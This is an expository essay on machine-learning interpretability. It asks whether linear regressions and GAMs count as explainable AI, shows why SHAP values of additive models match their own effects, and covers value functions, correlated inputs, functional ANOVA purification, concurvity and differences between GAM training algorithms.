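Here X̃ⱼ is an altered version of input j, s is a summary of the model's output, d measures the difference between two summaries, and E is the average. In the clinic, one could shuffle the smoking entries among the patients and record how far each score moves. If a quarter of the patients smoke, the shuffle changes the entry for 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 37.5% of them on average. Each change moves a score by 8 points, so the importance of smoking is 3 points. The same procedure works for a neural network, so by this definition a regression has explanations in the same sense as a black box, but they differ from its coefficients.

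Statisticians' blogs have carried harsher comments on the whole field. Jessica Hullman (2023), a computer scientist who writes on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, reported on a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, a co-author of Bordt's. In Hullman's summary, researchers can prove that explanation methods work in simple settings "where we don't really need explanations", including GAMs, but can guarantee little of use for deep networks. Hullman also overheard a researcher complain that the same workshop had rejected a paper because it wasn't about LIME or SHAP. If that is accurate, at least one set of reviewers used an even narrower definition than Rudin's.

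In a comment on Mayo's post, a reader who defends the techniques as tools for debugging models regretted that "colourful terms" such as explainability get more visibility. This complaint about marketing comes close to the lender example, but neither this reader nor Hullman nor Mayo objects specifically to presenting ordinary regression as AI. Rudin does not object to calling a regression machine learning, and describes a short scoring table with whole-number points as a machine learning model if an algorithm chose the points. Rudin does not count COMPAS, which experts designed by hand, as a machine learning model. Whether a regression is legally AI depends on statutory definitions.

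### Is a linear regression a white box at all?

Salih and Wang (2024), in *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?*, reject the assumption, shared by everyone discussed so far, that people can interpret a regression model. They want researchers to treat linear models the same way as complex ones. Their eight reasons concern linearity, explanations of single cases, correlated inputs, covariates, scaling, uncertainty, contributions to each class, and fairness.

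Some of these reasons are mistaken. Salih and Wang say that a linear regression gives only average effects, so a lender can't use it to tell a mortgage applicant what weakened the application. But the lender can compute each input's contribution for that applicant, just as the clinic did for the smoker aged 60. They also say that a regression can't show how inputs contribute to each of two classes, and that post-hoc methods are indispensable for this. But in a logistic regression, the log-odds of being healthy are the log-odds of being ill with the sign reversed, so an input that adds 0.7 to one subtracts 0.7 from the other.

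Salih and Wang's point about scaling is also weaker than it looks. They worry that coefficients lose their units when analysts standardise inputs, which means measuring them in standard deviations from the mean. Dividing a coefficient by the input's standard deviation restores the units. If the standard deviation of age is 12 years, a coefficient of 6 per standard deviation is the same as 0.5 per year.

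The objections about linearity and correlated inputs are stronger, but they mostly concern how well a coefficient describes the data. Salih and Wang give the example of hotel bookings in a European tourist city, which might rise with temperature up to a point and then fall. As with the straight line for age, the formula would misdescribe that pattern but still correctly describe the model's own predictions. When inputs are correlated, changing one while holding the rest fixed may be unrealistic, and quite different coefficients may fit the data equally well, but the chosen formula still shows how the model calculates its predictions.

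Covariate adjustment is a good reason not to call every linear regression a white box. Medical researchers sometimes remove the influence of age or sex from the other inputs before fitting a model. The coefficient for blood pressure then applies to the adjusted value, so a reader would need to know the adjustment as well as the coefficients to see how the model would treat men and women with the same reading.

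Salih and Wang concede that all their points apply to every machine learning model. That weakens the case for treating regression models and deep networks equally, because a deep network has the same problems and also makes calculations that nobody can follow. They do show that a readable formula can still leave a lot to explain.

Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, makes that point without denying that linear models are readable. Leblanc uses Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that look very different on a graph but have almost the same regression line. In one, a single point determines the slope. The formula doesn't show this, but a method that measures each case's influence on the fit would. Leblanc concludes that interpretability and explainability complement each other, and that it makes sense to apply explanation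 methods to interpretable models. This doesn't contradict Rudin and colleagues' remark that linear models don't need SHAP, because SHAP doesn't measure each case's influence on the fit.

### Four cases

Particular models make the rival meanings easier to compare. Suppose one hospital publishes a logistic regression for predicting a disease, and a company sells a similar model but keeps the coefficients secret. A second hospital fits a GAM to its patients' records, and a third fits a GAM to the predictions of a neural network it already uses.

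| Model | Narrow meaning | Broad meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Published logistic regression | Interpretable, so not explainable AI | Explainable AI |
| Secret logistic regression | A black box, which outsiders may try to explain | Explainable only to people who can see it |
| GAM fitted to patients' records | Interpretable, so not explainable AI | Explainable AI |
| GAM fitted to a network's predictions | Explainable AI | Explainable AI |

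The objection to the label is most convincing for the published regression, which is as readable as it ever was. Calling it "explainable AI" adds only the suggestion of an advance. That suggestion is more justified for the GAM fitted to records, because it took work to make readable models, such as the EBM, that could compete with black boxes, although "interpretable" would describe that achievement just as well.

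The secret regression is a black box only because it is secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be such a case, since its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. But secrecy doesn't make a faithful explanation impossible. Suppose an outsider knows that the clinic's secret score is linear in age and smoking and can ask for scores. A non-smoker of 40 gets 40, a non-smoker of 50 gets 45, and a smoker of 50 gets 53. From these three scores, the outsider can work out the half point per year, the 8 points for smoking and the starting value of 20. With a logistic regression, the outsider would first convert the probabilities to log-odds.

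The result is an exact explanation of a black box, so Rudin's rule that explanations must be wrong holds only for models that are too complicated to read. Rudin notes that outsiders could reverse-engineer a simple secret model, which gives companies a reason to make their models complicated. The broad meaning treats secrecy differently because it depends on the audience, so a secret model is explainable to the company's own staff but not to the patients.

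The broad meaning covers both GAMs, although their effects describe different things. Suppose the two have identical curves, and both add 5 points for a patient aged 60. At the second hospital, those 5 points are part of the patient's score. At the third, the score comes from the network, which may not contain any separate amount for age, and the 5 points are an estimate of how the network responds to age. If the second hospital's GAM fits the records badly, its predictions will be poor, but its effects will still describe exactly how it makes them. If the third hospital's GAM fits the network badly, its effects will misdescribe the model that scores the patients. Researchers can measure how closely such surrogates match their networks.

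Calling both GAMs explainable AI hides this difference, so the narrow vocabulary is more useful here. Salih and Wang's proposal to treat simple and complex models alike would hide it too. Anyone who reports effects can avoid this by stating which model the effects come from and whether that model makes the predictions. A GAM's role can change while its curves stay the same. If the third hospital switched off its network and began scoring patients with the GAM, the 5 points for age would become an exact part of each 60-year-old's score.

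## Why SHAP values of an additive model are its own effects

Rudin and colleagues' remark that sparse linear models don't need SHAP has a mathematical basis as well as a practical one, because SHAP in its usual form returns an additive model's own effects. This matters for the dispute about the label because hardly anyone denies that SHAP is explainable AI. If its output explains a prediction, the same numbers should explain it when they come straight from a regression.

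### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. His answer was to let the players join one at a time, credit each with the change in winnings on joining, and average the credits over every possible order. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the players and its prediction as the winnings. With M inputs, the credit of input i is

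φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The fraction is the share of orderings of all the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The value function v gives the prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

Shapley proved that, for a given v, his formula is the only one that meets four conditions, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) list in *Shapley Values*. The credits must add up to the total. Two inputs that always make the same difference must get the same credit, and an input that never makes a difference must get none. If two games are added together, each input's credit in the combined game must be the sum of its credits in the two games.

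The proof doesn't say what v should be. The clinic's formula can't score a patient of unknown age, so somebody has to decide what replaces a missing input. There are two main choices:

- The interventional value function keeps the known inputs at the patient's values and averages over the missing ones as they occur in the whole population: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where R is the set of missing inputs.
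- The observational value function averages the prediction only over people who share the patient's known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

The two agree if the inputs are independent. Suppose for now that age and smoking are unrelated among the clinic's patients, whose mean age is 50 and a quarter of whom smoke. For the smoker aged 60, the four values are:

| Known inputs | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 20 + 25 + 2 = 47 |
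| Age only | 20 + 30 + 2 = 52 |
| Smoking only | 20 + 25 + 8 = 53 |
| Both | 20 + 30 + 8 = 58 |

If age is added first, it raises the value from 47 to 52, and smoking then raises it from 52 to 58. If smoking is added first, it raises the value from 47 to 53, and age then raises it from 53 to 58. Age adds 5 points and smoking adds 6 in both orders, so their averages are 5 and 6, the same as their contributions in the formula.

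The same thing happens in every linear model. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, give a short proof for independent inputs. When input j joins, the patient's own value replaces the average one, so the prediction changes by the coefficient times the difference, whatever else is already known. An average of identical amounts is that same amount:

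φⱼ = wⱼ · (xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the result holds with the interventional value function even if the inputs are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee state this formula in their original paper but mistakenly give the model's intercept as the baseline. Their own definition of SHAP values requires the average prediction, which is 47 in the clinic. Adding 5 and 6 to 47 gives the model's prediction of 58, while adding them to the intercept, 20, gives only 31. The intercept is a correct baseline only when it equals the average prediction, as it does when an analyst has shifted every input to have a mean of zero.

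### From straight lines to curves

The proof also holds when the effects are curves. In a GAM without interactions, adding an input always changes the prediction by the height of its curve at the patient's value, minus the curve's average height. By convention each curve averages zero, so the SHAP value is the curve's height at the patient's value.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) proves a more general theorem about n-Shapley values, which give separate amounts to single inputs and to groups of up to n inputs. Ordinary SHAP values are the case n = 1. If a model is a sum of functions of at most n inputs each, its n-Shapley values recover those functions, as do two related methods that also give values to groups. Ordinary SHAP therefore recovers a GAM made only of curves, while a model with heat maps for pairs of inputs, such as GA²M,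 needs n = 2. Such a model can be split into curves and heat maps in more than one way, and the value function determines which split the method returns. The theorem holds even for dependent inputs with the interventional value function, but the observational version requires independent inputs.

The theorem rests on a construction that Bordt and von Luxburg call the Shapley-GAM. Any function can be written as a GAM if it may include interactions among any number of inputs, and a value function picks out one way of doing so. With two inputs, the pieces are

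- a constant, v(∅)
- a main effect for each input, v({1}) − v(∅) and v({2}) − v(∅)
- an interaction, v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For the smoker aged 60, the constant is 47, the separate effects of the two inputs are 5 and 6, and their interaction is 58 − 52 − 53 + 47 = 0. The interaction is zero because the clinic's formula has no interaction term. When a model does have one, ordinary SHAP divides it equally among the inputs involved. Conversely, every way of splitting a function into such pieces comes from some value function, so choosing a value function for SHAP amounts to choosing how to write the model as a GAM.

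Bordt and von Luxburg checked whether ordinary software recovers a GAM's effects in practice, since most SHAP programs estimate the values instead of calculating them exactly. They trained a GAM on census data about commuting and ran standard Kernel SHAP on it with default settings. For the input they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve, which was a series of steps. They claim only that recovery is fairly precise "at least in this simple example". The slope is zero on a flat step, but the SHAP values there still matched the height of the curve, so SHAP was not measuring how the prediction responds to small changes in a person's data.

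This also works for a single additive input in a model whose other inputs interact. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, considers sums of decision trees in which one input never shares a tree with any other. Trees without that input add nothing to its SHAP values, and the remaining trees depend on it alone. Its SHAP values therefore match its partial dependence curve, up to a vertical shift. This curve shows the average prediction when an analyst sets the input to each possible value for everyone.

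Mayer tried this on 82,017 synthetic insurance claims by injured workers. In a model with no interactions, being female added 0.32 to the logarithm of the expected claim, other things being equal, making it about 38% larger. A second model let eight inputs interact and kept only the worker's sex and the date additive. The SHAP values for sex and date still ran exactly parallel to their partial dependence curves. For the other inputs Mayer plotted, workers with the same value of an input had different SHAP values for it.

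The match also depends on which output is being explained. The insurance effects are additive in the logarithm of the claim, not in dollars, and a logistic regression is additive in log-odds, not in probabilities. The match also fails for a yes-or-no decision. Suppose, as before, that the clinic calls in everyone who scores above 48, which means smokers over 40 and non-smokers over 56. If 80% of patients are over 40 and 40% are over 56, half of all patients get a call. A 60-year-old patient is certain to get one, and a smoker of unknown age has an 80% chance. For a 60-year-old smoker, averaging over both orders of adding age and smoking attributes 35 of the 50 percentage points above the average to age and 15 to smoking, even though smoking contributes more than age to the score.

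*Additive Models Explained* shows that this step from score to decision also makes SHAP values harder to compute for a GAM made of classical smooth curves. A computer can find the SHAP values of the score quickly, but finding those of the decision is intractable in the worst case.

### When the inputs are correlated

The two value functions can disagree sharply once inputs are correlated. Take a model whose output is simply its first input, f = x₁, and which ignores a second input, x₂. Suppose that both are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. For a case where both equal 1, the observational method works like this:

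- If x₂ joins first, it gets 0.8, because cases with x₂ = 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8.
- If x₂ joins second, it gets 0, because x₁ is already known and settles the output.

The average for x₂ is 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for x₁. The interventional method gives x₂ 0 in either order, so x₁ gets the full 1. Only the interventional result matches the model's coefficients, which are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

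Correlation also changes the SHAP values of inputs the model does use. Suppose the clinic's smokers have an average age of 56, and 37.5% of its 60-year-olds smoke. The formula and the overall averages stay the same. The observational value for age alone is now 20 + 30 + 3 = 53, and for smoking alone it is 20 + 28 + 8 = 56. Age gets 6 points if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, while smoking gets 9 or 5. The SHAP values are therefore 4 for age and 7 for smoking, instead of 5 and 6. The Shapley-GAM now contains an interaction of 58 − 53 − 56 + 47 = −4, although the clinic's formula has no such term. Bordt and von Luxburg use a similar example to show that the observational version of their theorem needs independent inputs.

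Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in real data. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to records of 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten available inputs, but the observational method gave the other seven non-zero values. From these values, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model used the patient's sex. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that because there are many possible value functions, Shapley's uniqueness proof gives no reason to prefer one set of SHAP values.

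Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. Age and smoking may be connected in complicated ways in reality, but anyone can change one entry on the clinic's form and leave the others alone, and the entries are what cause the program's output. To find out what the program does with an entry, one should therefore break its connection with the others. Lundberg and Lee proposed the observational version and used the interventional one as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was right and that attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

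The observational version also has defenders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mostly uses it, and notes that the interventional version can feed a model impossible combinations of feature values. It quotes an earlier description of observational values as reflecting the information each feature communicates rather than its role in the model's algebra. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call this the "indirect influence" debate. If a lender removes a protected characteristic from its model but other inputs stand in for it, an observational value may reveal this. Chen and colleagues agree, but add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also reveal it.

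Chen and colleagues recommend choosing between interventional and observational SHAP values by purpose, since the former are "true to the model" and the latter "true to the data". In one test, they fitted a logistic regression to loan records and lowered each applicant's predicted risk by setting inputs to their averages, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is weak evidence, because in a linear model the interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting an input to its average, so that ranking was almost certain to do better.

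In their other, more informative test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a type of linear regression that tends to keep only one of several correlated inputs. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did. But the interventional values of a different regression, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, worked about as well. Fitting that regression took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. Even for learning about the data, then, it may be easier to change the regression than the kind of SHAP value.

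The interventional version is the better choice for explaining the clinic's score, because the question is about the formula. The most commonly used open-source packages also rely on it, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026).

### The parity argument

Suppose an analyst runs one of these packages on the clinic's formula and reports that age added 5 points to the patient's score and smoking added 6. A nurse with a calculator gets the same contributions from the coefficients, using the same patient and baseline. Anyone who accepts the analyst's report as an explanation of the score but rejects the nurse's has to point to a difference outside the reports, because their content is the same.

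The inventors of SHAP seem to accept this. Both co-wrote a paper with Chen that calls a linear model's coefficients "an interventional style explanation". Bordt and von Luxburg present their theorem as a "partial reconciliation" between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) cites the result as an appealing property of GAMs.

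But the argument is conditional, and a critic can reply that neither report is an explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat explanation as broader than dividing a prediction among its inputs, since it also includes examples and counterfactuals. They argue that every method of dividing a prediction relies on assumptions, and they cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Kumar and colleagues argue that reading Shapley values as measures of importance has mathematical problems. Bordt and von Luxburg themselves do not claim that SHAP suits every function.

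This reply shows that SHAP's popularity alone can't prove that regression effects are explanations. It is a weaker objection to the effects themselves, because most of SHAP's problems come from properties that an additive model lacks. SHAP averages an input's credit over the orders in which inputs can be added, and when the credit depends on the order, the average may not match the credit in any single order. In the clinic's formula, with the interventional value function, each input gets the same credit in every order. The only remaining assumption is the baseline, which the nurse can state in a sentence.

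Where the numbers came from doesn't affect whether the reports are true, though another reply is that it matters. The two methods do differ, since the analyst's program would have worked on a black box, while the nurse only rearranged a formula that was already in plain view.

The nurse's figures are exact, but SHAP programs often examine only a sample of the possible sets or orders, so their values can be inexact. Mayer and Wüthrich show that sampled Kernel SHAP is exact for a fully additive model once the sample contains enough different sets, but can be wrong when the model is only partly additive. In one of their examples, two of the five inputs had no interactions with the other three. The exact value for the first input was −0.8153, but Kernel SHAP with 100 random samples, each paired with its opposite, estimated −0.8593. A rival method that averages over orders got the values of those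 two inputs exactly right from a single order and its reverse.

The source of the numbers also affects what a reader can infer. A SHAP value of +6 for smoking, from a model that nobody can read, doesn't show what would happen to the score if the patient were a non-smoker. Bordt and von Luxburg note that individual SHAP values can't show whether a model consists of separate effects or complex interactions. The nurse, who knows that the formula is additive and that smoking contributes −2 for every non-smoker, can infer from the same +6 that the score would fall by exactly 8. If the origin of the numbers makes one report a better explanation, the better one is the regression's.

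None of this settles whether the regression should be called explainable AI. Running SHAP on the clinic's formula doesn't make the formula harder to read, so in the narrow sense of the term, neither the nurse nor the analyst has done explainable AI. If a lender runs SHAP on an ordinary logistic regression and advertises the output in log-odds, it could have calculated the same values from its coefficients and the average applicant's data.

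## When one model has several sets of effects

The nurse and the analyst both got +5 and +6 because they used the same baseline and the clinic's formula has no interaction term. If either condition fails, people can derive quite different sets of effects from the same formula, and each set will still add up to the right score.

The baseline is the easier problem. Suppose somebody adds 100 points to the shape function for age and subtracts 100 from the one for smoking. The smoker aged 60 now gets +105 for age and −94 for smoking, and adding these to the average of 47 still gives 58. Zhang and colleagues call this the most obvious way for an additive model's effects to be nonidentifiable, meaning that the predictions don't determine them. It does little harm, because both versions put a smoker 8 points above a non-smoker of the same age, and only one satisfies the convention that every curve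 averages zero over the data.

### How main effects and interactions trade places

A main effect is the part of a prediction that depends on one input alone. Moving points between main effects and an interaction is more serious, because it changes the differences between patients that a reader would attribute to each input. Take the version of the clinic's formula in which age and smoking interact. The clinic could write it in either of these ways:

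score = 20 + 0.5 · age + 8 · smoker + 0.2 · age · smoker

score = 20 + 0.5 · age + 18 · smoker + 0.2 · (age − 50) · smoker

For any given patient, the two formulas produce the same score. The smoking term is 8 points in the first formula, which is the difference smoking makes at age zero, and 18 points in the second, which is the difference at age 50. Someone who looks only at the smoking term will think that smoking adds that many points at every age.

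*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the same thing can happen with just two yes-or-no inputs, coded 1 and 0. AND equals 1 only if both inputs are 1, and OR equals 1 if at least one is. Since x₁ AND x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − (x₁ OR x₂), a model with only an AND interaction makes the same predictions as a model with two main effects and a negative OR interaction.

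Lengerich and colleagues propose giving the main effects everything they can account for and calling only the remainder an interaction. If the four combinations of inputs are equally common, the result is:

| x₁, x₂ | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction in AND | Interaction in OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0, 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
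| 1, 0 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1, 1 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |

The constant is 0.25 for AND and 0.75 for OR. The main effects are identical. The interactions differ only in sign, and both are versions of XOR ("exclusive or"), which depends only on whether the two inputs differ.

With numerical inputs, main effects can vanish altogether. Lengerich and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs, of which a simple case is

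x₁ + x₂ + x₁·x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

On the left, each input has a main effect with a slope of 1. The right side has no main effects, only an interaction and a constant. If the inputs are independent, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in the predictions under the left-hand form and all of it under the right-hand form.

Requiring every piece to average zero doesn't solve this. The same function also equals x₂ + x₁·(x₂ + 1). Both pieces average zero over the same inputs, but now x₂ has a main effect and x₁ has none.

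### Functional ANOVA and purification

The functional ANOVA (ANOVA is short for "analysis of variance") adds a stricter condition. It writes any function as a constant, a main effect for each input, an interaction for each pair, and so on up to the full set of inputs:

F(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

It also needs a weight w for each combination of input values, which is usually how common the combination is. With two inputs, the conditions are

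- Σ w(x₁) · f₁(x₁) = 0, summing over the values of x₁, and likewise for f₂
- Σ w(x₁, x₂) · f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = 0, summing over x₂ separately for each value of x₁, and likewise with the inputs swapped

The first condition is that each main effect averages zero. The second is that every row and every column in the table of the interaction's values averages zero. This rules out x₁·(x₂ + 1) as an interaction, because that product averages 1 when x₁ is 1. An interaction that meets the second condition is uncorrelated with every function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone, so no part of it can be moved into a main effect. For continuous inputs, the averages are computed with integrals instead of sums.

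Lengerich and colleagues give a procedure called purification that puts a model into this form. It works on any model made of tables, including EBMs and ensembles of decision trees. For a pair of inputs, the steps are:

1. Subtract from each row of the interaction table its weighted average, and add that average to the main effect of the input that labels the rows.
2. Do the same with the columns and the other input.
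3. Repeat both steps until every row and column averages zero, since adjusting the columns can disturb the rows.
4. Subtract from each main effect its own weighted average and add it to the constant.

The predictions never change, because any amount subtracted from one table is added to another. For AND with equal weights, the rows of the table are (0, 0) and (0, 1), which average 0 and 0.5. Subtracting each row's average leaves (0, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), whose columns average −0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting each column's average then gives the interaction shown above, after a single pass. A model with interactions among three or more inputs needs the same procedure, starting with the interactions that involve the most inputs.

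*Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2024) uses purification to convert ordinary boosted trees exactly into a readable list of curves and heat maps. The method is limited to trees at most three splits deep because the tables for four or more inputs are very large and sometimes impossible to purify in practice.

Skipping purification can lead to strange conclusions. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on California house prices, and the raw heat map for latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The problem disappeared after purification. They traced it to the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco, which the raw heat map had mixed with the interaction.

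Lengerich and colleagues also reinterpret an earlier simulation study of genetic data, which had seemed to show that random forests (averages of many decision trees) were poor at finding interactions. The study used five designs, including "interaction only" and "synergistic". After purification, the interaction was equally strong in the four designs that had one. Even "interaction only" had main effects, and those of "synergistic" were three times as large. They therefore conclude, more optimistically, that the forests could find interactions but did so more readily between inputs with strong main effects.

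### The effects depend on the population

The weights in these conditions come from a population, so the same model can have different effects in different populations. Suppose two clinics flag every patient who both smokes and has high blood pressure, and that smoking and high blood pressure are unrelated at both clinics. At the first clinic, 90% of patients have high blood pressure, so the main effect of smoking is to raise the chance of a flag by 90 percentage points. At the second, only 10% have it, so the main effect is 10 points. Both figures are correct, even though the clinics use the same rule.

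Lengerich and colleagues tried three sets of weights on real data: equal weights for every combination, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. In models that imitated COMPAS, the choice of weights noticeably changed the strength of the main effects. In a GA²M that predicted deaths in intensive care, the curve for age hardly changed. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that had many interactions in the model, changed a lot after purification, and its shape near 50 depended on the weights.

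They consider the true distribution of the inputs the right choice but note that it is seldom known. Equal weights are convenient, but they give combinations that no patient has the same weight as common ones. The choice of weights plays the same role as the value function in Bordt and von Luxburg's Shapley-GAM.

Correlated inputs cause a further difficulty. When inputs are independent, a main effect is the average prediction at each value of the input, minus the overall average. If smokers tend to be older, however, their average score includes some of the effect of age. The generalized functional ANOVA therefore replaces this formula with a calculation that keeps the same conditions but uses weights that reflect the correlation.

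For the clinic whose smokers average 56 years old, this method gives the 60-year-old smoker 5 points for age, 6 for smoking and no interaction. The original effects meet the conditions, and if the clinic has smokers and non-smokers of every age, no other set does. Observational SHAP gave the same patient 4 points for age and 7 for smoking.

Statisticians had known since the 1990s that, under certain assumptions, exactly one set of effects meets these conditions. But for correlated continuous inputs, they had no explicit description of the functions that could serve as effects. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give one in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. For each group of inputs, they multiply polynomials in the separate inputs and divide the product by the group's probability density. Any function with finite variance is a unique sum of these building blocks, so its effects can be found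 by estimating the blocks' coefficients by regression.

Ferrere and colleagues tested a simple version, limited to main effects and pairs, on four types of model and six datasets. It reproduced at least 85% of the variance in every model's predictions. Some of the shortfall must come from the estimator itself, because it recovered only 94% of the variance in the predictions of a neural additive model of California house prices, and that model has no interactions to miss. Ferrere and colleagues present the estimator as a proof of concept and leave analyzing its errors to later work.

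Their theorem requires every combination of values within the inputs' ranges to have some chance of occurring. The clinic's data would not meet this requirement if they included both age and year of birth. An earlier paper by the same group, *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026), shows that for inputs with a limited number of categories, the effects may not be unique if some combinations can't occur. The paper plays down the problem on the grounds that one can choose the simplest set of effects. But if two inputs are always equal, attributing the whole effect to the first is as simple as attributing it to the second.

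### Different models that predict equally well

Variables are rarely perfect copies of each other, but near-copies are common, and they let models with very different effects fit the records about equally well. Suppose the clinic does record year of birth. Its model could add half a point for each year of age, or it could add 2 points for each year of age and subtract 1.5 for each year between the patient's birth and today. The two models give every real patient practically the same score, but age has four times the effect in the second.

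This is an example of concurvity, which Zhang and colleagues define as follows. A function hᵢ of one input is approximately a sum of functions of the others:

hᵢ(xᵢ) ≈ Σ hⱼ(xⱼ), summing over the other inputs j

We can then add a multiple of hᵢ to the shape function of input i and subtract the same multiple of hⱼ from the shape function of each other input j. This hardly changes the predictions, but it can change the shape functions by any amount.

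Two inputs can have this problem even if they are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero and x₂ is its absolute value. A V-shaped curve for x₁ then adds exactly the same amount to each prediction as a straight line for x₂.

Flexible models make this problem worse. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a deep network can produce concurvity in a finite sample by interpolating. If no two of the clinic's patients were born on the same day, a wiggly enough curve for age could match every patient's smoking status, even if age and smoking were unrelated in the wider population.

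Zhang and colleagues tested how far this ambiguity goes with simulated data in which they knew the right answer. The outcome was

Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

and X₅ was itself X₃² plus a little noise, so X₃⁶ was a good substitute for X₅³. They trained neural additive models on different sets of inputs, five times each:

| Inputs | Average test error |
|---|---|
| All | 0.5205 |
| X₁, X₅, X₆ | 0.5281 |
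| X₁, X₃, X₆ | 0.5387 |

The noise alone had a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models came close to the best possible result. The gap between the two smaller models was about as large as the variation between training runs. But a reader of the first smaller model would conclude that X₅ matters and X₃ is unnecessary, while a reader of the second would conclude the reverse. Only the first matches the formula for Y, though the second is partly right because X₃ affects Y through other inputs. Nobody could tell from the test errors which model had the right inputs.

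### A penalty for overlapping effects

Siems and colleagues try to resolve the ambiguity during training. They add a penalty to the model's error:

error + λ · average of |Corr(fᵢ(xᵢ), fⱼ(xⱼ))| over all pairs of inputs

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every pair of contributions is uncorrelated, perfect concurvity is provably impossible. The penalty therefore discourages a model from using two large effects that mostly cancel each other, as the 2 points and −1.5 points do in the clinic's second formula.

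They tested the penalty on California house prices, training neural additive models from 60 random starting points with and without it. Without the penalty, the contributions of population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, while with it both were small and the importance of most inputs varied less between runs. The curve for median income, which had little correlation with the other inputs, hardly changed. The penalty raised test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

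Zhang and colleagues doubt that the penalty makes the effects any more correct. When two inputs are identical, it makes the model use only one, and which one is arbitrary. Siems and colleagues had found this themselves in a toy example. On the housing data, the penalty also encouraged models to rely on only one of a set of correlated inputs, such as latitude and longitude, and the importance of these inputs fell into two clusters across the runs. Each model became simpler, but whether a reader credits latitude or longitude might depend on which model they have.

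Zhang and colleagues also tried the penalty on the function min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂, with inputs correlated at 0.9. Stronger penalties made the two curves less correlated, but the curves still depended on each other non-linearly, and it remained hard to see what either input contributed. The example is not quite a fair test of the penalty, because min(x₁, x₂) contains an interaction that no sum of two curves can represent.

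A simpler problem arises when two correlated inputs both affect the outcome. In the clinic whose smokers are older, the true contributions of age and smoking are correlated, so a strong enough penalty would bend the line for age away from its true, straight shape.

### Conflicting curves from different algorithms

The choice of training algorithm can also change which effects a reader sees. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained GAMs with several algorithms on ten datasets. The four best algorithms were nearly equal in accuracy, with average scores between 86.4 and 86.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

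One dataset recorded whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended. A version of the EBM that improves its most useful curve at each step scored 74.5 and gave race almost no effect. A model made of smooth curves called splines scored 74.3 and gave race a strong effect. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with the length of a defendant's stay. A third model, which favours flat curves, scored 74.2 and showed no effect of length of stay.

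Chang and colleagues warn against trusting the model without a race effect just because it is slightly more accurate. An algorithm that tends to use few inputs may leave race out and get the same information from inputs correlated with it. The curve for race is then flat, and an auditor who looks only at that curve will miss a pattern that still affects the predictions.

They then generated artificial outcomes from known curves to see which algorithms could recover them. Each algorithm tended to do best on curves made by its own kind of model. In real data from intensive care, the tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. But the tree-based models also produced a drop at 175 and a jump at 225 in artificial data where the true curve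 was smooth, so abrupt changes at those values are weak evidence of a change in treatment.

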